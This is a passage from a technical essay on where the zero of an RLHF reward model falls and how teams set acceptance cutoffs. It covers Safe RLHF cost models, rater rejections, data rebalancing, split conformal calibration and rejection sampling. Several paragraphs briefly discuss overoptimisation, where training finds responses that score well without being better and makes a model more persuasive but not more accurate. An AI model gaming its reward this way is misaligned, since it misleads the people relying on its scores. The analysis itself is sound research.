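That is less of a problem for training than for deciding whether a response is acceptable. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues want a reference that the model can realistically reach, and they tune it. When they combined the two goals, they used the median response as the reference for both in best-of-n sampling, but raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning. Their results are good evidence that a prompt-specific zero improves training, but give no reason to think a response just above that zero is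 good enough to use.

### Labelling single responses as good or bad

The most direct method is to ask raters whether a response is acceptable. A model trained on these labels outputs the log-odds that a response is acceptable, like the outcome reward models described earlier, so a score of zero means a 50% chance that it is. But the labels don't distinguish the better of two acceptable responses. *Safe RLHF* combines such labels with comparisons.

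Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train one reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm, in which higher scores are worse. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or harmful, with "safe" reserved for responses that posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked responses to the same prompt by harmlessness. Write s = +1 for a harmful response and s = −1 for a safe one. If raters judged y₁ more harmful than y₂, the loss for the pair is

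−log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ · C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ · C(y₂) )

The part with the difference is the ordinary comparison loss. The other two parts push the costs of harmful responses above 0 and those of safe responses below 0. Dai and colleagues point out that each label is equivalent to a comparison with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary between harmful and safe and has a cost of 0. This imaginary response serves as a reference response, but nobody has to write it.

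Their training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Adding a constant to the costs changes which policies satisfy that limit, so this training depends on where zero is set. An average limit also lets very safe responses make up for harmful ones. If half the responses have a cost of −3 and the other half have a cost of +2, the average is −0.5, which looks safe even though half the responses are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation".

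The cost model's zero was fairly accurate but less stable than its ranking. With it, the model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round of training, then 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two, after researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model's accuracy at ranking pairs stayed between 74% and 76%. The share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5% over the three rounds, though this reflects the whole training method, not just the zero. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier that predicted only the labels, and harmlessness improved much less.

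Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five responses to one prompt have five labels but form ten pairs. In their example, two kinds of response are both safe, but raters consistently judge one slightly more harmful. If the safer kind has a cost of −0.9 and there are two comparisons for every label, the other ends up at about +0.1, which marks a safe response as harmful.

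This argument depends on counting each label once. Dai and colleagues' loss includes both labels for every pair, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. With that loss, the slightly more harmful response ends up at −0.45, halfway between −0.9 and 0, which is still on the safe side of zero. A team that counts each label only once should take the argument seriously.

The cost model did make such mistakes in practice. Pandit and colleagues report that it gave a cost of 0.80 to a harmless reply that advised calling a locksmith. They blame part of the problem on words such as "lock picking", so mixing labels with comparisons may not be the cause. Their alternative trains on labels alone, and human evaluators preferred the resulting language model in about 60% of comparisons. Pandit and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, so the result doesn't isolate the effect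 of the labels.

It is easy to use zero as the threshold for acceptable responses without noticing that no labels put it there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) counts responses with a cost above 0 as harmful, but it trains its cost model with only the comparison loss, which does not set the threshold at 0.

The zero can also drift after a model has learned it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model first to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, then on comparisons. The model scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, compared with 93.0 for ratings alone and 92.7 for comparisons alone. Combining the two improved the ranking, but the comparison loss doesn't keep the scores on the original 0-to-4 scale.

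*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the labels in a way that prevents this. Its reward model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9. During training, the labels "bad", "normal" and "good" steer scores towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, while comparisons still raise the score of the better response. On RewardBench, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points when the labels were added.

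Even without the labels, that model generally scored 100 hand-picked good responses above 5 and 100 bad ones below 5. The model computes its score from the probabilities that a language model gives to the numerals 1 to 9, and those numerals probably already work as ratings because of the language model's training text. The zero therefore probably came from outside the comparisons, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about them. The hand-picked responses were also clear cases, so they are weak evidence about scores near the floor.

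### Comparing answers to different prompts

If raters also compare responses across prompts, chains of comparisons connect all the responses, and the separate unknown offsets for each prompt become a single unknown constant. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth reward function, a neural network's scores approach the true rewards up to one additive constant. A team could set that constant with a small number of acceptability labels, rather than labels for every prompt.

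In the worked example, such comparisons would place B1 between A3 and A4. A cutoff between A2 and A3 would then reject every answer to B as well. This works only if raters judge how well each answer meets its own request. If polish or difficulty impresses them, a scholarly but wrong answer to B may rank above a plain and correct answer to A, and the scores will again depend on the prompt for the wrong reasons.

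Sun and colleagues tested the idea with 40,000 comparisons for each of six language models and two datasets. Reward models trained on pairs of answers to different prompts were better at picking the best of 500 answers than those trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One explanation is that answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so raters make fewer mistakes. The benefit was largest when the two answers to the same prompt were about equally good.

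The experiments used another reward model with added errors in place of human annotators. A reward model can score two unrelated answers even if a person would find the comparison meaningless. If it learned from same-prompt comparisons, as most do, its scores also contain an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Picking the best of 500 answers to one prompt depends only on their order. The experiments therefore support using cross-prompt comparisons to learn the order within a prompt, but the case for a shared zero depends on the theorem and on the untested assumption that people can make these comparisons sensibly.

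### What a rejection by an annotator means

The outside-option model treats every choice of "none of these" as evidence that both answers are below the floor. But a rater may also choose it because they can't decide between a correct answer that is rude and a polite one that is wrong, or because they don't know enough about the subject to judge.

The wording of a "neither" option affects where the zero falls. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators could choose "Neither response is valid" only when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Otherwise they had to pick one, or skip the task if they couldn't rate it. If two mediocre answers were both unusable but one was clearly better, annotators would still have to pick a winner. A zero based on this option would therefore mark the point where answers become too bad to be worth comparing, which is some way below the point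 where they become acceptable.

The dataset's creators then excluded the rejections. That makes sense for a comparison loss, which can't use a pair without a winner, but it discards the information that could have set a zero. The published figures don't show how much of this information the creators discarded. Fewer than 10% of samples ended up with fewer than three useful annotations, but that figure combines rejections with skipped tasks.

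The obvious remedy is to offer "both bad", "both good" and "can't tell" as separate choices, and to use only the first as the outside option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly gave language models separate "equal" and "it depends / cannot decide" answers to moral dilemmas, and left both out of the rankings. Separate answers are easy to add, but people would still need examples of where "bad" begins.

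AI annotators may not reject often enough. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems with a "none of the above" option. No model chose it when a valid solution existed. When none existed, three models chose it 56% to 61% of the time, and a Claude 4.5 model chose it only 3% of the time. The problems were puzzles with explicit conditions, and the models are no longer current, so these rates may not apply to judging essays or code.

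The effect on the zero depends on how far the annotator's rejection rate falls short of what it should be. Suppose an annotator should always reject a certain kind of pair but does so only 60% of the time, and splits the remaining choices evenly between the two responses. Each response then gets a reward of log(0.20/0.60), or about −1.1, which is still correctly negative. If the annotator rejects these pairs only 3% of the time, each response gets log(0.485/0.03), or about +2.8, so unacceptable responses score as if they were excellent.

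The problem is harder when raters can't tell that B1 is wrong and accept it, because the zero then marks what convinces them instead of what is correct. More labels from the same raters won't help. Experts or automatic checks could supply better labels, which would also be useful for comparisons, but these sources cost more and aren't available for every kind of task.

### Whose standard sets the zero

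This objection is easier to answer for differences between prompts than for differences between people. The outside option lets every prompt have its own threshold, which raters apply without stating it. But a strict rater and a lenient one can agree on every comparison and still disagree about what is acceptable. A rater's general strictness cancels in a comparison because it applies to both responses, but it moves the zero when the rater judges whether a response is acceptable.

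Suppose strict raters accept a response 10% of the time and lenient raters accept it 90% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 50% and the response scores 0, the same as a response that every rater finds borderline. If the next batch of raters is 80% strict, the rate falls to 26% and the score to about −1.0, although the response hasn't changed.

Supporters of a meaningful zero can reply that somebody has to set the standard anyway, and that labels at least make it visible. A team can record which rater gave each label, estimate each rater's strictness and decide whose standard should apply. Narrower questions also help. When Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.0% and 66.5%, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference. But someone still has to choose between the strict and the lenient standard, because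 the scores don't determine which one to use.

### How rebalancing the data moves the zero

Machine-learning teams often even out their training data when one answer is much more common than the others. With an outside option, this changes what zero means. Let Q(i) be the share of choices that went to option i in the original data, and H(i) its share after rebalancing, with 0 standing for "none of these". Rho and Lee, who apply a result from the economics of choice, give the reward that the model then learns:

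r′ᵢ = rᵢ + log( H(i)/Q(i) ) − log( H(0)/Q(0) )

Suppose raters see two responses at a time. They reject both in 60% of cases, choose the first in 20% and choose the second in 20%. A team then resamples the data so that each outcome makes up a third.

| Choice | Original share | Rebalanced share | log(H/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 20% | 33.3% | 0.51 |
| Response 2 | 20% | 33.3% | 0.51 |
| None of these | 60% | 33.3% | −0.59 |

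Every score rises by 0.51 + 0.59, which is ln 3, or about 1.1. The order within each prompt stays the same, so a test of ranking accuracy wouldn't detect the problem. In the worked example, the scores of the answers to B move from −0.5, −0.9, −1.4 and −1.6 to 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.5. Three wrong answers, B1, B2 and A3 (now at 0.9), score above zero, so a cutoff of 0 misclassifies three of the eight answers, where before it misclassified none.

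Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing and suggest treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs improvement. If a team has already rebalanced its data and knows the original shares, it can undo the shift by subtracting the extra terms, here 1.1, from every score. But if a team removes all the rejections, H(0) is 0, the shift is infinite, and no correction can recover the zero from the remaining data.

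A team can collect more data on hard prompts, and so see more rejections, without shifting the zero, as long as it keeps every choice that raters make on those prompts. The zero shifts when the decision to keep an example depends on whether the rater rejected the responses. A cleaning step that discards "unhelpful" annotations can therefore shift the zero, even if nobody thinks of it as rebalancing.

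## The view that acceptance needs a separate calibrated test

A team that doesn't trust its reward model's zero point can leave the scores unchanged and find a cutoff by experiment. It labels a sample of responses as acceptable or unacceptable, then sets the cutoff high enough to reject most of the unacceptable ones. If rebalancing the training data has raised every score by 1.1, the cutoff will also be 1.1 higher, even if the team doesn't know why the scores rose.

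People who favour this approach want the reward model only to rank responses well. How high a response must score depends on what the team will do with it. A team might tolerate one bad example in ten in a training set but only one in a hundred among answers to patients. It can meet both standards by setting two cutoffs on the same scores, which isn't possible with a single threshold at zero. Labelled outcomes also let the team state an error rate in advance, which it can't do from the zero point alone.

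### How split conformal calibration sets a cutoff

The standard method is *split conformal calibration*. "Split" means that the team sets the cutoff using labelled responses that were not used to train the reward model. For example, the team might want a cutoff that lets through at most 5% of unacceptable responses.

1. Freeze the language model and the reward model.
2. Collect responses exactly as the system will produce them in use, and label them until 99 are unacceptable.
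3. Score those 99 responses and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the 95th smallest score as the cutoff, and accept a new response only if it scores strictly higher.

This works because a new unacceptable response from the same process as the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. It beats the cutoff only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/100. Ties can only lower this probability, because a response that ties with the cutoff fails. The argument holds however accurate the reward model is, as long as the 100 responses are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived was equally likely.

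Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, gives the general proof. With n calibration scores and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95. With fewer than 19 unacceptable responses, k exceeds n and no finite cutoff can guarantee 5%. A guarantee of 1% takes at least 99.

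The 5% is an average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 99 unacceptable responses and no ties, the true rate for any one cutoff has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so an unlucky team could easily let 8% through. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread for an email filter with a 1% target. It was 0.6 percentage points with 100 calibration emails and 0.2 with 1,000, and the paper recommends at least 1,000.

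The guarantee limits the share of unacceptable responses that the system accepts, but a large share of the accepted responses can still be unacceptable if most responses are. Suppose a cutoff passes 5% of unacceptable responses and 50% of acceptable ones. If 40% of all responses are unacceptable, about 6% of the accepted ones will be unacceptable. If 90% of all responses are unacceptable, that figure rises to about 47%, even though the cutoff still passes only 5% of unacceptable responses.

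A team that has promised its users a limit on bad answers needs to control the second share, the proportion of accepted answers that are bad. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that this share is the more useful one. It is also harder to control, because a higher cutoff may remove good answers faster than bad ones and so raise the proportion that are bad, even though it never increases their number. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) identifies this as a problem for standard conformal risk control, which assumes that the error moves in only one direction as the cutoff rises. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to errors that can rise or fall, and use it to limit the share of false claims in medical answers.

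A cutoff is also valid only for the procedure that produced its calibration scores. If the system draws sixteen responses and returns the best one that passes, it has sixteen chances to accept a bad answer when all the responses are bad. If the draws are independent and each bad answer has a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 56% of the time. Calibrating on the highest score among sixteen bad responses corrects for this. One version of Rho and Lee's sampling procedure likewise uses a different threshold for each number of samples drawn.

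### Global shifts and per-prompt offsets

The cutoff adjusts to any change that preserves the order of all the scores, not just a constant shift. It can't adjust to per-prompt offsets, because they change how answers to different prompts rank against each other.

The guarantee limits only the average rate of false acceptance, so it can hold even if the system accepts every bad answer to one kind of prompt. Suppose that 95 of the 99 unacceptable calibration responses come from prompts like A in the worked example and score −0.2 or −1.2. The other four come from obscure technical questions like B and score between 1.9 and 3.0. The 95th smallest score is then −0.2, so the system rejects every bad answer to prompts like A and accepts every bad answer to prompts like B. If about 4% of unacceptable responses in use come from prompts like B, the average rate of false acceptance is about 4%, which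 satisfies the guarantee.

Including more prompts like B in the calibration set makes the cutoff stricter, with a different cost:

| Source of the 99 unacceptable responses | Cutoff | Good answers to A accepted | Bad answers to A accepted | Bad answers to B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 from prompts like A, 4 from prompts like B | −0.2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 50 from prompts like A, 49 from prompts like B | 3.0 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
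| A separate set of 99 for each kind of prompt | −0.2 for A, 3.0 for B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

Calibrating a separate cutoff for each group makes all eight decisions correct, and the 5% guarantee then applies to each group. The team must recognise the groups before it sees the labels and collect enough unacceptable responses for each. Separate calibration helps only to the extent that prompts within a group have similar offsets. The team cannot calibrate a cutoff for every prompt, because a new prompt has no labelled responses. It could first remove much of the offset, for example with the outside-option model, and then calibrate a cutoff on the corrected scores.

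Real scores can differ this much between subjects. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had three language models debate multiple-choice questions with ten options and averaged the probabilities the models gave each option. It then calibrated a threshold for each subject so that the options above it would include the correct one 95% of the time. After the last round, the threshold was 26% in mathematics and 0.3% in law. The system could settle on a single answer to 98.2% of the mathematics questions but only 6.2% of the law questions. A single threshold for all subjects could have included the correct option 95% of the time on average, but far less often in law.

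An average can also hide differences within a single benchmark. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) calibrated answer sets for CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, and allowed them to miss the correct answer 30% of the time. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the sets missed it 22.6% of the time overall, but the researchers' measure of misses rose to 34.0% when they broke the results down by set size.

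### Calibrated cutoffs compared with tuned ones

A simpler approach is to try several cutoffs on labelled data and keep one that seems to work. Bista and colleagues used public collections of email to compare this approach with calibration. They tuned one cutoff on a validation set, calibrated another on 2,000 legitimate emails, and aimed for a 1% error rate with both. The error here is flagging a legitimate email, which corresponds to accepting an unacceptable response because each is the error that the cutoff must limit.

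| Scoring model | Distinct scores | Legitimate emails flagged: tuned | Legitimate emails flagged: conformal | Phishing and spam caught: tuned | Phishing and spam caught: conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal cutoff met the target for all three models, while the tuned cutoff met it only for BERT. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to estimate a 1% rate to within about half a percentage point, so sampling error can't explain the 4.0%. The more likely cause is that Claude gave only 11 different scores. Many emails share each score, and a cutoff that falls on one of them flags every email with that score. The conformal rule is conservative about ties, but a team could get the same protection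 by checking how its tuned cutoff treats them.

Meeting the target made GPT-4o nearly useless as a filter, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject it for this purpose. Averaging three GPT-4o runs produced finer scores, which raised the share of phishing and spam caught to 73.2%, with 0.5% of legitimate emails flagged.

The debate experiment also found that calibrated rules separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as simpler rules do. In 586 of 4,158 cases, all three models agreed on a wrong answer. The conformal rule flagged 81.9% of these cases for a person to check. A fixed cutoff of 0.95 on the top probability flagged 79.4%, and two tuned rules flagged 79.7% and 80.0%. Of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer, the fixed cutoff unnecessarily flagged 26.8% and the conformal rule 31.9%. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore present the guarantee and the list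 of plausible answers as the method's advantages, and don't claim that it catches more errors.

How many answers a system can accept depends mostly on the quality of the ranking. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on translating English into formal logic, works out the two extremes. Suppose a share p of translations is wrong, and the team allows a share α of all translations to be both wrong and accepted. A score that ranks every correct translation above every wrong one lets the team accept a share 1 − p + α. A score with no information lets it accept only α/p. With p = 30% and the same limit of α = 5%, the team can accept 75% of translations using the first score and 17% using the second.

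### When the model never writes an acceptable answer

Many conformal methods return a set of answers and guarantee that the set usually contains an acceptable one. No threshold can deliver this if the model never wrote an acceptable answer. Wang, Kuang and colleagues derive the lowest error rate that a method can promise. If m of N calibration questions have no acceptable answer among the samples, it is

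m / (N + 1)

With 60 such questions out of 500, the team can't promise an error rate below 12%. Drawing more samples helps, but slowly. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model gave no correct answer to 9.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems, even with 256 attempts at each. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figure was 6.4%.

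This limit applies to guarantees that a system will supply a good answer. Guaranteeing that it won't use a bad one is easier, because it can refuse. Mouzouni builds refusal into the guarantee with a method that puts each question to a model ten times, groups matching answers and ranks them by frequency. For each calibration question, the method records the rank of the first acceptable answer. If there isn't one, it records the rank after the last answer, which stands for "none of the sampled candidates". Calibration then determines how many ranks the returned set should cover, and the set includes "none" if it extends past the last answer.

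GPT-4.1's sets met the 90% target on all five benchmarks, with only 2.0% to 4.4% of questions getting neither an acceptable answer nor the warning. But the warnings were little help in deciding which answers to doubt. On three of the benchmarks, the calibrated sets included the first two places, and "none" is in second place when all ten answers agree. The warning therefore appeared on 72% to 90% of questions in those benchmarks, including easy ones that the model always got right.

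Other methods specify what the system does when it runs out of samples. *SAFER* (2025) calibrates the number of samples, and abstains if even the largest permitted number can't reduce the error rate to the target. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, calibrate a threshold and draw responses until one passes. Their theory treats abstention as another response, which the system draws with a small fixed probability.

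In an experiment on writing biographies, the system stopped after 50 attempts, and the experiment compared two ways of handling failures. When the system abstained after a failure, the share of fully factual outputs stayed on target at every abstention probability tested. In the worst case, where every failure counts as a false answer that the system accepts, the target held at abstention probabilities of 10% and 20%, but the system missed high targets when the probability was close to zero. Because the error rate depends on how failures are handled, a team has to choose the fallback before calibrating.

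### How training against the score breaks the guarantee

The main objection to a calibrated cutoff is that its guarantee holds only while new responses resemble the calibration set. Users' requests can change after release, for example when they begin to ask about a new subject. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on one collection of legitimate email and tested it on another, where it flagged 2.1% of messages instead of the intended 1%. Training the language model to raise its scores threatens the guarantee more directly, because it changes the unacceptable responses as well as the good ones.

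The KL-penalised optimum, which reweights responses by exp(r/β), shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the scores of unacceptable responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a cutoff of 1.645 lets 5% through. For a normal distribution, the reweighting gives

exp(−r²/2) · exp(r/β) ∝ exp( −(r − 1/β)²/2 )

so the distribution keeps its width and its mean rises by 1/β. With β = 1, the old cutoff lets 26% of unacceptable responses through. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, it lets 64% through.

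The accepted answers don't necessarily get worse when the 5% guarantee fails. Suppose half of the original responses are acceptable, and the scores of those responses average 2, also with a standard deviation of 1. Training with β = 1 makes acceptable responses more common, and the unacceptable share of accepted answers falls from about 7% to 4%. This benefit depends on the model having acceptable answers to shift towards. It has none on a prompt like B, so training only makes more wrong answers pass.

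The benefit also disappears if training finds responses that score well for reasons other than quality. Practitioners call it *overoptimisation* when the score keeps rising after the true quality has levelled off or begun to fall. AI judges are biased towards assertive phrasing, which suggests that this could begin easily.

A credit-scoring model can similarly lose calibration when applicants adapt to it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) combined a public credit dataset with simulated applicants who change their details to suit the model. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of prediction intervals calibrated on the original data fell well below its 90% target. A method that retrained to account for the applicants' reactions kept coverage close to 90%, but its intervals were wider. The size of the drop is little evidence of how large it would be for language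 models, which training pushes towards high scores over many thousands of updates.

### Reusing old labels and collecting new ones

Prinster and colleagues offer a way to keep using the old labels. When a team changes only the language model, it can calculate how much more or less likely the new model π is than the old model π₀ to write each labelled response. If ℓ is 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 otherwise, then

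average of ℓ under π = average of ℓ · π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) under π₀

If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to give a response, that response counts three times in the estimate of the new model's risk. Prinster and colleagues warn against using such estimates to pick the most heavily optimised model that still looks safe, because this favours models whose risk happens to be underestimated. Their method instead calibrates a cap on the ratio of new to old likelihood and rejects some of the new model's responses to stay within it. The guarantee assumes that the prompts and the standard of acceptability stay the same.

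Reweighting loses precision quickly as the model changes. In the normal example, 1,000 labelled responses have an effective sample size of about 370 when β = 1 and about 18 when β = 0.5, by the usual formula. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that the resulting guarantee holds only on average, and that high variance can make it fail for a particular calibration set. Reweighting also cannot account for a kind of mistake that is absent from the old data.

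After substantial training, a team therefore needs fresh labels. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the updated scorer, collecting a new calibration set and recalculating the cutoff before the system goes back into use, whether the model or the prompt has changed. The same order suits a language model trained against its reward, where the team would finish training and then calibrate on the finished model's outputs.

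Labelling takes more work as the model improves, because unacceptable responses become rarer. If 5% of responses are unacceptable, a team must label about 2,000 to find 99 of them, and about 20,000 to find 1,000. The team can't reduce this work by labelling only responses that look suspicious, because the unacceptable ones found that way are not exchangeable with those the system will encounter.

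Yu and colleagues reduce the number of checks needed by methods that search a ranked list for the first acceptable answer. They check the top answer to every calibration question, then the second answer to each question that still lacks an acceptable one, and so on, stopping once further checks can't change the threshold. This avoids long searches on questions where the model has few or no good answers. It gave the same results as going through the questions one at a time, with 15% to 82% fewer checks. For the 3-billion-parameter mathematics model and 300 calibration questions, the number fell from about 8,385 to 1,523. A cutoff on single responses doesn't involve such searches, so it wouldn't benefit in the same way.

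AI judges could provide labels much more cheaply, but "acceptable" in the guarantee then means whatever the judge labels acceptable. Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 judge single answers without showing it the correct one, and it approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote them. Newer judges may do better, but even the lowest of these rates could make a cutoff far too lenient. The wrong answers that a judge approves are left out of the unacceptable responses used for calibration, and they are probably the most convincing ones, with the highest scores. If a judge approves the top-scoring 38% of wrong answers and the team calibrates on the rest, a cutoff meant to let 5% of wrong answers through lets through about 41%.

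## Whether training needs a minimum acceptable score

Labelling responses for a calibrated cutoff takes work, so a team should first check whether its training method needs one. Policy-gradient training with a group-mean baseline doesn't. In *rejection sampling*, a simpler method, developers have the model write several responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. They then have to decide which responses are worth imitating, and fine-tune the model on those as if a person had written them. Lambert writes in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that many prominent projects have used the method but that no standard recipe exists.

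### Three ways to select responses

Lambert describes two selection rules. Developers can keep the best response to each prompt, or pool all the responses and keep the top K. A third option is to keep every response that reaches a fixed cutoff. Lambert illustrates the first two with these scores:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
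| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first rule keeps one response to each prompt. The overall top five includes two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, and a cutoff of 0.7 happens to keep the same five. Suppose the reward model's offset for prompt 5 were 0.3 higher, which would raise every score in the last row by 0.3. The next table shows how many responses each rule would then keep from prompts 1 to 5, in order.

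| Rule | Original scores | 0.3 added to prompt 5 | 0.3 added to every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to each prompt | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Top five overall | 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| Cutoff of 0.7 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 3, 3, 3 |

Choosing the best response to each prompt depends only on how that prompt's responses rank against each other, so neither shift changes the selection. Choosing the top five responses overall gives the same result when all the scores shift equally, but not when only one prompt's scores shift. Because the total is fixed at five, adding two responses to prompt 5 removes the only selected response to prompt 1 and one of the two to prompt 3. With a cutoff, the offset on prompt 5 changes the selection only for that prompt, but shifting all the scores triples the size of the training set.

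The pooled rule also changes which prompts the model trains on, which makes it harder to test whether the rule works. Lambert's companion code uses school math problems and pairs each rule with a control that picks the same number of responses at random. If the reward-selected run doesn't beat its control, the scores aren't giving useful information. But if the top K beats its control, the pooled rule may have picked better responses or just more useful prompts. A second control could separate these explanations by randomly drawing as many responses from each prompt as the pooled rule did.

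### Prompts with no acceptable response

In the worked example, keeping the best response to each prompt would train the model on A1, which is good, and on B1, which is wrong, because the rule selects a response even when none is good. A similar problem arises when a system feeds its best earlier answers back to the model. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) suggests that on hard problems the top-k pool may contain only bad answers that are slightly better than the rest.

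A team that can recognise such prompts could drop them, but this tilts the training data towards easy prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the model gives acceptable responses 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% on hard ones. If it writes four responses to each prompt, about 66% of the hard prompts get no acceptable response. If the team keeps the best acceptable response to each remaining prompt, hard prompts make up 26% of the training data instead of half. If it keeps every acceptable response, their share falls to 10%. Sampling more responses to hard prompts helps, except on prompts like B, where there is no good response to find.

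The team could instead ask a person to write an answer, which supplies what the model lacks. The team can use the floor to decide which prompts to spend money on. Prompt B is an obscure technical question, though, so the human answer may be wrong too unless an expert writes it.

Training on the least bad response makes sense if scores below the floor measure progress. A program that passes seven of ten tests may be closer to a working program than one that passes two, and a model that learns to write the first may later write one that passes all ten. But B1, a confident wrong answer to a factual question, may score higher than B4 only because it is better written, and training on it then makes the model more persuasive but not more accurate.

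Failed answers can also be repaired. CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), has an AI judge check whether the source text supports each generated answer, with a default cutoff of 0.7. If an answer fails, the library can make up to five more attempts and keep the first that passes. This recovers some usable data, but it also gives bad answers more chances to pass, as drawing sixteen responses does.

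The library also applies a cutoff to pairs of responses for preference training. It keeps a pair only if the better response scores above the cutoff and the worse one below it, on the grounds that two good responses are too similar to learn from. With a cutoff of 0.7, this rule discards a pair scored 0.95 and 0.72 but keeps one scored 0.71 and 0.69. A minimum gap between the two scores would be a better way to ensure contrast, and adding a constant to every score wouldn't change the gap. A minimum score for the better response is still useful if developers also want the model to imitate that response.

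### Evidence on cutoffs for training data

*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of a cutoff. The model trained in the study writes out its reasoning and then generates an image. It produced 100 samples for each of about 3,500 prompts. A second model judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the score was that model's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no". A score of 0.5 is therefore meant to indicate that a match is as likely as a mismatch.

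Keeping only samples that scored at least 0.5 left 204,181 of 357,300, or 57.1%. The alternative was *reward weighting*, which keeps every sample but multiplies its training loss by exp(5z), where z is the number of standard deviations the score is above the average for all samples. The table gives results on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, and on a test of how accurately images reproduce written text.

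| Training | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.78 | 0.020 |
| All samples, weighted equally | 0.79 | 0.010 |
| Samples scoring at least 0.5, weighted equally | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| All samples, weighted by reward | 0.83 | 0.189 |

Chen and colleagues ran GenEval on the original model's image-only mode with eleven random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.006, so the advantage of reward weighting is unlikely to be evaluation noise. More surprisingly, discarding the supposedly worst 43% of the data made no clear difference on either test (second and third rows).

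One likely reason is that the cutoff let too many bad images through. On a separate set of images labelled by an object detector, a cutoff of 0.5 accepted more than half of the incorrect ones. The judge was better at ranking: it picked the better of two images for the same prompt about 75% of the time. Reward weighting makes more use of that ranking. A sample with an average score gets a weight of 1, while the highest-scoring sample gets 262, so weighting is much more selective than a cutoff that keeps more than half the data. Weighting also made the image part of the loss larger overall, which may have contributed to the gain. The study gives good reason not to use a cutoff of 0.5 with this judge, but a higher one, such as 0.9, might have done much better.

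Per-prompt offsets affect reward weighting too. Adding the same constant to every score leaves z unchanged, just as it leaves the top K unchanged. But if one prompt's scores are too high by half a standard deviation, all its samples get about twelve times the weight they should. Standardising the scores within each prompt would remove the offset, but it would also give a large weight to the best wrong answer to prompt B.

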